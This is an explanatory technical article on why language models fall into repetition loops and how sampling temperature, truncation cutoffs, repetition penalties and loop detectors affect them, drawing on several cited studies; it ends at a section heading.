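# Breaking Language Models Out of Repetitive Loops: Context Resets, Injected Noise and Turn Limits

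## What a repetition loop is, what sustains it and how it is detected

A repetition loop is a failure of text generation in which a language model's own earlier output makes more of the same output likely, so the text stops progressing. The model may print one sentence until it hits the length limit, fill the rest of a numbered list with a single name, or keep returning to one doubtful fact for thousands of words. Loops waste computing time and often leave the user without an answer. They have long been a problem in small models, but better training data had made them rarer in ordinary chat models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe how loops have returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

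How often a model loops depends heavily on the task. In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues built 700 problems to provoke loops, including square roots to hundreds of decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, looped on 62% of them. In their thinking modes, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025, looped on about 5% and never on the competition mathematics problems used for comparison.

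Developers can respond to a repetition loop by making the choice of words more random, penalizing words the model has already used, clearing or rewriting the text it works from, inserting new text, capping the length of a run, or retraining the model.

### Text generation, one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it, including the user's prompt and everything the model has produced so far. At each step, the model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software then picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the context for the next step.

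Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened the distribution (low values) or flattened it (high values). As temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

This procedure doesn't check whole paragraphs for repetition. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, a model has produced "The main reason is" twice, so it computes the next token from a context that already contains the repeated phrase. If the most probable continuation completes the phrase again, greedy decoding selects it, adding another copy to the context.

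### Three kinds of loop

A verbatim loop repeats the same token sequence exactly. In a typical case from *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a model using greedy decoding continued an article about a crater with the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", then kept repeating it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) formally defines a text w as having entered a cycle of length n at position T if w(t) = w(t + n) for every position t from T onward.

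In a list-collapse loop, a model keeps numbering a list but starts giving the same answer for every entry. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied loops in Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models, in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* They asked E2B, the smallest version they tested, to list all 88 constellations in alphabetical order. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans". A search for exact repeats can miss this kind of loop because the number at the start of each line changes.

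In a self-correction loop, a model keeps returning to one uncertain point in new words without settling it. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the 31B version of Gemma 4 for every episode of the television series *The Wire*, it could generate thousands of tokens about a single title, with lines such as "S1E6: The Detail...no...I am looping." The model kept looping even after correctly identifying the problem. Some of these runs later became verbatim loops that repeated a short correction formula.

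Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "doom loop" for verbatim loops, while Lazaridis and colleagues reserve the term for self-correction loops.

### How a loop starts

Entering a loop and staying in one are separate events with partly separate causes, and a remedy may work on one of them only.

Reasoning models often start looping after they reach an impasse. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping runs with 50 that did not loop, and found that words of reconsideration such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition began. Liquid AI looked at which token opened each loop in an early version of one of its small models. The most common was "the", at 11% of cases, followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But", at 2% to 5% each, so no single word is the trigger. Liquid AI interprets this as the model defaulting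 to tokens with a high general probability when it is uncertain how to go on.

Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, looped under greedy decoding in 51% of runs on the hardest competition problems and 13% on the easiest. They trace the underlying cause to errors in what a model has learned, which can occur when the right next step is hard to learn and a step back is easy. But models can loop without being stuck. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems, because they often reached the answer, presented it, and then repeated announcements such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Long arithmetic can also lead to loops, because a decimal expansion can legitimately contain a run of zeros long enough to fill the recent context with copies. Duan and colleagues found such number loops in base, chat and reasoning models.

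Some apparent loops are caused by software bugs. Raschka lists a wrong end-of-turn token, code that feeds the model its prompt without the latest token, and stopping checks that miss a stop phrase because it spans several tokens. These bugs are worth ruling out before changing any sampling setting.

### Why a loop continues

In 2022, Xu and colleagues placed up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context of a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of each token in each successive copy. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Adding more copies almost always raised it further, until it levelled off. The researchers named this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even with sequences of randomly drawn tokens, so it does not depend on meaning. It was stronger for sentences that had a high probability to begin with, which are the kind greedy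 decoding produces.

The same thing happens in newer models. Pipis and colleagues observed that the distribution over next tokens looks fairly normal at the beginning of a loop and narrows as the loop runs. They also showed that a small amount of repetitive training data can create this behavior. They trained a small model from scratch to find routes through a graph, and in one version, one training example in a thousand was a route that only went back and forth. This made no noticeable difference early in a route. But once the model had gone back and forth a few times, the probability of doing so again climbed toward 1, while it stayed roughly constant in the version trained without those examples. Real training corpora contain a good deal of repetitive text, so a large model has probably seen far more than it needs to learn this behavior.

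Duan and colleagues add an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the models they studied, most of the weight falls on the first few tokens of the context and on roughly the last 128, with little in between. This works well in ordinary writing, but when the last 128 tokens are all copies of one passage, the weight on recent tokens falls entirely on copies, and that measured weight grows as the loop continues. The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the evidence is correlational. Any verbatim loop fills the recent text with copies, whether or not the attention pattern keeps it going.

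Their second finding is that looping runs start to repeat in meaning before they repeat word for word. They represented each sentence by the average of the model's internal activations, sorted the sentences of a run into 200 clusters, and tracked the order in which the run visited them. Looping runs began to cycle through the same few clusters while the wording was still changing. At the first exact repeat, entropy (a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are) dropped almost to zero. The activations for the same token in successive cycles then became nearly identical.

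The sources disagree somewhat on how quickly a loop takes hold. Xu and colleagues and Pipis and colleagues describe a climb over several repeats, whereas the plots of Duan and colleagues show a sudden collapse at the onset. They may differ partly because they start counting at different points. If the model has already been repeating the same ideas in different words, the context is primed for repetition and the first exact repeat comes late in the process, which would help explain why the model is nearly certain by then.

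Repetition may also have more than one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon tested this with Pythia, an older family of open research models. They gave the model the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue greedily. In 82% of cases, the output became repetitive. For each repeated phrase, they built a second prompt that already contained the phrase twice, so the model only had to continue a visible pattern. Both prompts led to the same output, token for token, but the token probabilities differed. After the ordinary opening, the repeated tokens had a high probability from the first cycle. After the prompt with two copies, their probability started low and rose steeply.

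The attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism, also differed between the two conditions. Two supported the cycle in both. One strongly promoted the cycle after ordinary openings but worked against it after the copied prompts, and another was active only after the copied prompts. After ordinary openings, the two shared heads peaked abruptly at the second cycle, when the context first held enough copies to set a pattern. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can begin by one route and then, through its own output, activate the model's general ability to copy patterns. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and none was a reasoning model, so the specific heads will not carry over to current systems, but the general mechanism may.

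Other researchers have looked for parts of the network that drive repetition. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work on "repetition neurons", which tend to detect a repeating pattern in the middle layers and reproduce it in the top layers. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) reports signals in the early layers, well before repetition becomes prominent in later ones. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) isolated activation patterns that increased repetition in three models when strengthened. Switching these patterns off reduced repetition, and the team reported no loss of performance.

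*Qwen-Scope* (2026) also found features that stay near zero in normal answers and surge during endless repetition. Unexpectedly, legitimate repetition used the same features. A remedy aimed at repetition in general therefore risks damaging legitimate uses, such as refrains and tables with recurring field names, along with runaway loops.

### How long a loop lasts

Simple arithmetic shows the effects of self-reinforcement. If a loop has n tokens and the decoder picks the next loop token with probability p, after applying temperature and any other sampling settings, the loop survives one full cycle with probability pⁿ. If p stays constant, the loop lasts an average of 1/(1 − pⁿ) cycles, counting the one in which it breaks.

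Raising p, the probability that each token continues the loop, from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a 10-token loop last about ten times as long. At p = 0.99, the chance of completing another cycle is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the loop lasts about 10 cycles on average. At p = 0.999, the chance is about 0.99 and the loop lasts about 100 cycles.

| Probability of each loop token | Chance of surviving a 10-token cycle | Average number of cycles | Penalty that brings the loop token to even odds |
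|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 100 | 6.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.2 |

The table does not cover greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A loop token with a probability of only 0.4 still has an effective p of 1 as long as every other token is less probable, so a model usually cannot leave a loop under greedy decoding.

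In a real loop, p rises as the copies accumulate, so a run that doesn't leave early may never leave. Suppose the chance of leaving is 40% in the first cycle and halves with each cycle after that. About 52% of runs then leave within the first two cycles, another 9% leave later, and the remaining 39% never leave, even though every token is sampled at random. If p instead levels off below 1, as Xu and colleagues found on average, every loop would end eventually, but it may need far more tokens than the output budget allows.

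Intervening early is easier for the same reason. The last column of the table shows how much must be subtracted from the loop token's score, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, to bring the token down to even odds. This amount is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and it more than quadruples between p = 0.9 and p = 0.9999. A small reduction is enough at the start of a loop, but one large enough to break an established loop may also distort healthy text if the same setting applies there. Intervening early also leaves fewer copies to clear from the context.

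A single token off the repeated path breaks the loop, but the earlier copies of the repeated text remain in the context and continue to make a return more likely. In one run that Pipis and colleagues reproduce, the model left a loop about how to sort two letters, restated the question several times, then entered another loop about sorting letters and never left it. The useful measure is therefore durable escape, meaning that the run is still out of the loop many steps later.

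### Predicting a loop before the words repeat

If circling in meaning comes first, a monitor could raise an alarm before any text repeats. Duan and colleagues built a monitor in which a simple classifier gives each sentence a score x, which is high when the model's activations resemble those of a loop. The monitor keeps a running total, S = max(0, previous S + x − r), where r is the average score in normal runs. A steady series of high scores raises the total, while the effect of an isolated one fades. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

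Across eight open reasoning models, the monitor predicted between 64% and 76% of loops of repeated sentences. Its warnings came 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began, on average, which leaves ample time to act. It also flagged 24% to 34% of the runs that never looped. That false positive rate is high for ordinary use, although Duan and colleagues call it low. Their test sets held about as many looping runs as normal ones, whereas loops are rarer in ordinary use. If 5% of runs loop, a monitor that catches 76% of them and wrongly flags 28% of the others will be right in about one alarm out of eight. Such a monitor could trigger a mild measure, such as a slightly higher temperature for a few sentences, but it is wrong too often to justify cutting a run off.

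### Detecting a loop in the text

Most systems use a fixed rule to detect a loop only after the text itself has started repeating. Three recent rules differ considerably in how much repetition they require.

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. Lazaridis and colleagues check only the end of the output, looking for a unit of 5 to 40 tokens repeated verbatim at least three times. Their second test, for list collapse, flags four consecutive lines that are identical once their numbering is removed. Liquid AI requires a section that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.

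The table shows what these thresholds mean in practice by calculating the persistence of a 10-token loop that has just completed its first copy. It assumes that each further loop token has the same probability.

| Rule | Length of loop before the rule fires | Chance of lasting that long at 0.99 | Chance at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens, 20 times (Pipis and colleagues) | 220 tokens | 12% | 81% |
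| 5–40 tokens, three times at the end (Lazaridis and colleagues) | 30 tokens | 82% | 98% |
| Four repeats, 60 characters (Liquid AI) | 40 tokens | 74% | 97% |

The 20-occurrence rule thus mainly records loops that have locked in and misses most of those that end on their own. This suits a study of finished outputs, but if the aim is to stop a loop while it runs, the rule detects it late. The delay grows with the length of the repeated text. A repeated 100-token paragraph has to run for more than 1,900 tokens before the rule detects it.

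A looser threshold can count ordinary repetition as a loop. When Pipis and colleagues required only 10 tokens to occur 10 times, the measured loop rate of QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that repeated an algebraic expression because the problem called for it. Moderate changes to either number around the strict setting made little difference.

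Lazaridis and colleagues checked their detector against human judgment. Reviewers read 81 outputs, most of them from Gemma 4 models before and after changes to their weights, without knowing the detector's results. The first two judgments differed on 12 outputs, which shows that people also find some cases hard to classify. A third judgment settled these, giving 44 outputs with repetition and 37 without. The detector flagged 41 outputs, 36 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, was 0.878. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, was 36 out of 44, or 0.818. With samples this small, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9.

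On the same outputs, Liquid AI's rule had a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.591. It raised one false alarm and missed 18 cases, 12 of which were list collapses, a form it does not check for. It was the more cautious detector on these outputs, but on 400 outputs from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, it flagged 181 while the Gemma detector flagged only 74. The Qwen outputs have no human labels, so it is not known which count is more accurate. The order probably reversed because the Gemma detector checks only the end of the text, and only for repeated units of up to 40 tokens, while reasoning models may repeat whole paragraphs. Loop rates from studies that use different detectors are not comparable, and a detector that does well on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

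The harm done by a detection error depends on how the detector is used. False alarms inflate the loop rate in a study, but they destroy good answers in a live system that cuts off or redirects flagged runs. In longer runs on the constellation prompt, for example, the 31B version of Gemma 4 often checked its list before answering by going through the last letters of the alphabet and noting "(none)" after each. The list-collapse test mistook these lines for a loop in eight runs. All eight went on to give the complete list of 88, which an automatic cutoff would have prevented. In a training pipeline such as Liquid AI's, which turns detected loops into examples of what to avoid, a false alarm teaches the model to avoid legitimate repetition, so high precision is worth some lost recall.

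A missed loop runs until the token budget is gone, and the user pays for every token. It also makes the remedy under test look more effective than it is. All three rules look for repeated wording, so they detect little or nothing in a self-correction loop that keeps rephrasing. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the unmodified 26B version of Gemma 4 on the three prompts most likely to cause trouble, with budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Of 48 runs, 17 ended in a verbatim loop, and another 17 used up the whole budget on self-correction without locking into an exact repeat. If a remedy only turned the verbatim loops into self-correction loops, it would look like a complete cure under these rules, even though no more users would get an answer.

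## Raising the randomness of sampling

Developers usually respond to a looping model by raising the temperature. Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, and they found in their own experiments that this removes most loops. But common sampling settings can cancel the effect, and a model that no longer loops may still take far longer than it should to answer.

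### How temperature changes the odds

The decoding software divides each token's raw score, z, by the temperature, T, before it converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. For any two tokens, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is the ratio at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T.

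Suppose that at temperature 1.0 the next token of a loop has a 99% chance of being sampled and a single alternative has the other 1%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduces the alternative's chance to about 0.05%, while raising it to 2.0 increases that chance to about 9%. If the same probabilities apply at every token of a 10-token loop, the loop lasts on average about 210 cycles at 0.6, 10 at 1.0 and fewer than two at 2.0.

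An established loop needs a higher temperature to break. Once the loop token's probability reaches 0.9999, a temperature of 2.0 gives the alternative only a 1% chance of being sampled.

The same temperature also applies to text that isn't repetitive. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 unsuitable tokens. At temperature 1, the model picks an unsuitable token 1% of the time. At temperature 2, it does so 91% of the time, because each of the 10,000 gains a little probability. This extreme example shows why high temperatures normally come with a rule that discards unlikely tokens.

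### Cutoffs that close the exit

*Control the Temperature* (2025) lists the common rules for truncation, or discarding tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) proposed for high temperatures, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.05, the cutoff is 0.02 when the top token's probability is 0.4 and about 0.05 when it is 0.99.

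Min-p therefore becomes stricter as the model's confidence rises. This makes sense in ordinary text, where high confidence usually means there is one good continuation. In a loop, confidence is just as high even though the continuation is bad, and the cutoff removes the token that would have ended the loop. Top-p has the same effect, since a loop token with a probability above p is the only token kept.

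The table applies three cutoffs to the two-way choice above, assuming that the software adjusts the temperature first.

| Temperature | Chance of leaving, no cutoff | With top-p 0.9 | With top-p 0.95 | With min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 9% | 0 | 9% | 9% |

With any of these cutoffs, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 has no effect on this loop. If the software discards tokens before it adjusts the temperature, the model cannot leave the loop at any temperature. Top-k is less of a problem here, because it always keeps the second most probable token when k is at least 2.

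Once the probability of every token in a cycle exceeds the top-p threshold, sampling behaves like greedy decoding and the loop can no longer end by chance. This suggests that temperature, used with ordinary cutoffs, works mainly by preventing loops from becoming established. Some terminal agents raise the temperature only after they detect a loop, which leaves normal text unaffected. Developers who do this may also need to loosen the cutoff.

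Newer truncation rules make very high temperatures usable, but they may not help with loops. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) compared several rules with greedy decoding on creative writing. η-sampling, an older rule, won about half of its comparisons at low temperature and almost none at high temperature. Min-k sampling, which separates the cutoff from the temperature, still won 52.8% at a temperature of 10. These tests did not measure looping. If the cutoff does not depend on temperature, raising the temperature cannot bring back a token that would have ended the loop but was removed by the cutoff.

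### Loop rates in open reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues presented the most detailed test of temperature as a remedy at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. For each problem, they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, which gave 7,200 responses per model. Each response could run to about 30,000 tokens. They applied no repetition penalty and kept each model's default top-k and top-p.

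All nine models looped at low temperature. Looping decreased as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the top of the range.

Smaller models looped more. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, the loop rate under greedy decoding was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Distilled models, as these are called, could also loop far more than the teacher models they learned from. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning. The teacher is also about twenty times larger, which fits their account because a student may fail to learn for lack of capacity.

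The gap between hard and easy problems described earlier supports the same conclusion. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B had a loop rate of 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones. The researchers ranked the problems in each 15-problem exam by a model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared greedy loop rates on the hardest five and the easiest five.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. Separating their two kinds of loop resolves part of the disagreement. In their data, loops of repeated sentences become rarer with size, falling from 45% to 36% between the 7B and 32B versions of the distilled Qwen models, and from 10% to 4% between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3. But number loops in Qwen3 rise from 19% to 26% over the same range, so the total barely changes. Their data also show that distillation doesn't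 always increase looping. An 8B Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 looped on 15% of their problems, compared with 29% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. How well the student matches the teacher probably matters more.

### Risk aversion

Pipis and colleagues identify two ways that errors in learning cause loops. They call the first risk aversion. At a difficult point in a solution, the useful next step may be hard to learn because the model cannot distinguish it from several wrong ones. Restating a known fact is easy to learn, but it leads back to the same point.

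Their Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. In its setup, there are n equally common types of situation. For type i, the training data contain a hard action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy action a₀ with probability p. The correct hard action is different for each type, while the easy action is always the same. A learner that cannot tell the types apart has to use the same probabilities for all of them. The best fit to the training data gives p to the easy action and (1 − p)/n to each hard action.

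The proof follows from the training loss. If q₀ is the probability that the learner gives to the easy action and qᵢ the probability it gives to hard action i, the average loss is −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log qᵢ. This loss is lowest when the learner gives each action a probability equal to its overall frequency in the data.

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the easy action keeps its probability of 0.3, while each hard action gets only 0.07. The hard actions still have a total probability of 0.7, so the learner has the right overall tendency to move forward but can't distinguish the hard actions from one another. Greedy decoding compares single actions, so it picks the easy one every time. This happens whenever n is larger than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.3 here, so three indistinguishable hard actions are enough.

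Applying the temperature formula to these probabilities shows how much randomness can help. The last column assumes that after every wrong choice, the model returns to the same decision and samples again independently.

| Temperature | Easy action | Correct hard action | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.07% | about 1,460 |
| 0.6 | 53% | 4.7% | 21 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 7% | 14 |
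| 2.0 | 17% | 8.3% | 12 |
| Without limit | 9.1% | 9.1% | 11 |

Most of the benefit comes from raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.6. No temperature can make the correct action more likely than any of the other ten, so the average never falls below 11 tries. A learner that could tell the situations apart would need 1.4 tries at temperature 1.

### The star-graph experiments

To test this mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model on the route-finding task mentioned earlier. Each problem was a star-shaped graph in which a start node led to a root, and from there five paths of equal length led each to a different end point. The prompt listed the connections with shuffled labels and named one end point as the goal. In the training examples, a walker moved one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

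Only the choice at the root is hard, because every other node has a single way forward. A model that can't tell which path leads to the goal should give each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back. As expected, under greedy decoding the trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, well below the 20% expected from random guessing.

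Higher temperatures reduced the shuttling, but accuracy rose only to about chance. The training walks never included a wrong path, so the model had learned to return to the same path after every reset. The researchers then trained a second version on walks that sometimes included wrong paths. Its accuracy was near zero under greedy decoding and about 72% at a temperature of 1, whereas a perfect learner would almost always reach the goal within the same budget. The second version's walks were also 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's (67.4 steps against 24.6).

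Limited capacity had a similar effect. With shorter paths, the standard 12-layer model learned the task and didn't loop at all. A two-layer model returned from the root to the start about 10 times per greedy run, and a one-layer model about 53 times. At a temperature of 1, the one-layer model still found the goal in only 15% of cases, partly because it often sampled steps that didn't exist in the graph.

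### Repeating the same mistake

The second cause, temporally correlated errors, applies even when no step is especially hard. A model slightly prefers one option at a decision point, the option fails, and the model still has the same preference when it returns to that point.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem that asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. The model correctly derived that the four digits in odd positions and the four in even positions must each add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not available. After reaching this contradiction, the model started again and made the same mistake, then repeated the cycle five more times. It eventually left the loop by making a new mistake,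 then got stuck for good rechecking a list of sums.

In the graph version of this mechanism, the training walks followed the five paths in random order and returned to the start after each wrong end point. The model learned to give each path close to the ideal 20% probability at the start, but under greedy decoding, small deviations made it take the same path repeatedly. It visited its most frequent path almost 12 times per run and found the goal in 44% of cases. At the positive temperatures tested, this count fell to about two and accuracy rose to about 99%.

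Copying earlier choices does not fully explain these preferences. The model's top choice stayed the same between consecutive visits to the root 80% of the time. Its second choice stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never selects it. When the researchers changed the training walks to favor paths not yet tried, greedy repetition disappeared.

The two causes can also combine. In a larger graph with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path half the time and split the rest evenly among four wrong ones. After a failed attempt, a model can recognize the path it just tried but may still be unable to tell the other nine apart. The best fit to the data then gives the failed path a probability of 0.125 and each of the others about 0.097, so greedy decoding chooses the failed path again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the strong looping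 they saw in this graph, where accuracy rose from 15% under greedy decoding to 80% at a temperature of 1.

### Handing a stuck answer to the teacher

Graph walks are much simpler than written reasoning, so Pipis and colleagues checked whether real students also give too little probability to useful steps. They cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers at points where it was stuck, then sampled 50 continuations of the same text from each of OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher at two temperatures. GPT-5 then judged whether each continuation made a specified kind of progress, such as correcting the mistaken equation.

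| Where the student was stuck | Temperature | Student made progress | Teacher made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-pairing problem, start of the final loop | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility problem, first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility problem, final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

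The teacher at temperature 0.7 did better than the student at 1.0 at all three stuck points, so a better model helped more than a higher temperature. The higher temperature helped the student considerably in the two final loops but hardly at all with the contradiction, where the student was wrong about the sums. These results support the researchers' account, but three stuck points from two problems are too few to show how common each mechanism is.

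Under greedy decoding, the teacher escaped from the first two stuck points in all five attempts, but from the third and last it continued the student's loop every time. By then the text contained several rounds of the student's repeated mistakes. Even a model that rarely loops by itself can do so when it continues from a context like this.

### What temperature leaves unsolved

Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a stopgap. Their results support this when the errors in learning are large, but a higher temperature can almost solve the problem when the errors are small. In the five-path graph with correlated errors, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 29.6 steps, close to the training walks' average of 29.9.

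Duan and colleagues also found that more random sampling reduced loops without eliminating them. They tested open models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, and number loops persisted even at 1.0. They see this as evidence of a strong built-in bias toward repetition. But their setting for 1.0 included a top-p of 0.9, so the software always chose any digit whose probability was 0.9 or higher. Once a number loop was established, sampling would have been almost deterministic. Their result shows that a typical configuration fails to stop such loops, but it doesn't show whether a high temperature would stop them without the cutoff.

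The most consistent drawback for users is the length of the answers. At high temperature, few of OpenThinker3's answers looped, but they remained substantially longer than its teacher's. Users who pay by the token pay for every extra step, and a long answer may reach its length limit before it is finished.

Raising the temperature can improve or reduce accuracy, depending on the range. Duan and colleagues, citing earlier literature, warn that it often makes reasoning less accurate. Between 0 and 1, however, it often makes reasoning models more accurate, because a run stuck in a loop never reaches an answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results in mathematics and reasoning. The risk to accuracy is mainly at higher settings, where unsuitable tokens become likely enough to disrupt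 a calculation. In the star graph, accuracy dropped slightly at very high temperatures because the model began to choose connections that did not exist.

Sampling also makes results harder to reproduce, which matters when a developer is looking for a bug or comparing two prompts. Greedy decoding should give the same output each time, but in practice it may not. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue the letter-pairing answer five times under greedy decoding, they got two different texts, one with the correct answer and one that missed a case. AWS's documentation page *Claude Opus 4.7* notes that a temperature of 0 did not guarantee identical responses.

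Users of many commercial models can no longer adjust the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, does not support temperature, top-p or top-k. Google's models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore all three settings, and Google plans to have future models reject requests that include them. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still tells developers to remove them. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. Users of these models who run into a loop have to change the prompt or the context instead.

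## Penalizing repeated words and phrases

A repetition penalty lowers the scores only of tokens that have already appeared, or that would continue a copy of earlier text. This makes it a more direct remedy for verbatim loops than raising the temperature, which changes the odds of every token, but it can also suppress words that ordinary text has to repeat.

### Penalties on single tokens

The decoding software applies a penalty to a token's raw score, z, before it computes the probabilities. The multiplicative repetition penalty, which comes from a 2019 language model called CTRL, treats positive and negative scores differently:

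z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0

z′ = z × θ if z < 0

A θ of 1 has no effect, and common settings are about 1.1 to 1.3. The penalty applies to every token in the context and is the same whether the token has appeared once or a hundred times.

The presence and frequency penalties subtract an amount instead:

Presence: z′ = z − α

Frequency: z′ = z − α × c

Here α is the strength of the penalty and c is the number of times the token has appeared. N-gram blocking instead bans any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text.

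A variable name in a program shows how these rules treat a word that has to recur. Suppose a model has written the following code and should now write `total`:

```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
return
```

Suppose `total` has a score of 20 and the only serious alternative is `sum`, which has a score of 17 and has not appeared yet.

| Rule | Chance of the correct name |
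|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% |
| Multiplicative, θ = 1.1 | 77% |
| Multiplicative, θ = 1.3 | 17% |
| Presence, α = 1 | 88% |
| Frequency, α = 0.5 (three earlier uses) | 82% |
| Frequency, α = 0.5 (ten earlier uses) | 12% |
| N-gram blocking, n = 4 | 95% |

The frequency penalty starts out mild but grows each time the name appears. N-gram blocking has no effect here because `return` is new. But if the function needed a second line such as `total = total + tax`, the rule would forbid the plus sign, however high its score, because the text already contains `total = total +`.

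### The same setting on different models

The effect of the multiplicative penalty depends on a model's scores themselves, not only on the differences between them. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine where zero falls. If the scores in the example were 10 and 7, `total` would still have a 95% chance without a penalty, but θ = 1.3 would lower that to 67% rather than 17%.

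Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, measured this effect by running five models twice under greedy decoding, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs produced identical outputs without a penalty and with a presence penalty, but with a multiplicative penalty of θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed. A multiplicative setting that works well on one model is therefore a poor guide to what will work on another.

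Hollows also tested JSON, a data format that reuses braces, commas and quotation marks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, wrote JSON objects to fit 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% were valid. At θ = 1.1, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, 95.5% were valid, but at 1.3 only 23% were. Another such program, llama.cpp, applies the penalty only to the last 64 tokens by default. With that limit, only 12% of outputs were valid at 1.3, compared with 29% when the penalty covered the whole text, because recent tokens include the punctuation that JSON needs next.

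Applying the multiplicative penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities removes the dependence on the zero point, and it restored JSON validity to 97% at the same θ. But it weakens the penalty most where a loop is strongest. A token with a probability of 0.9999 has a logarithm of about −0.0001, and multiplying that by 1.3 changes almost nothing. If one other token had all the remaining probability, greedy decoding would choose it only if θ exceeded about 92,000.

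### A side-effect test on Gemma 4

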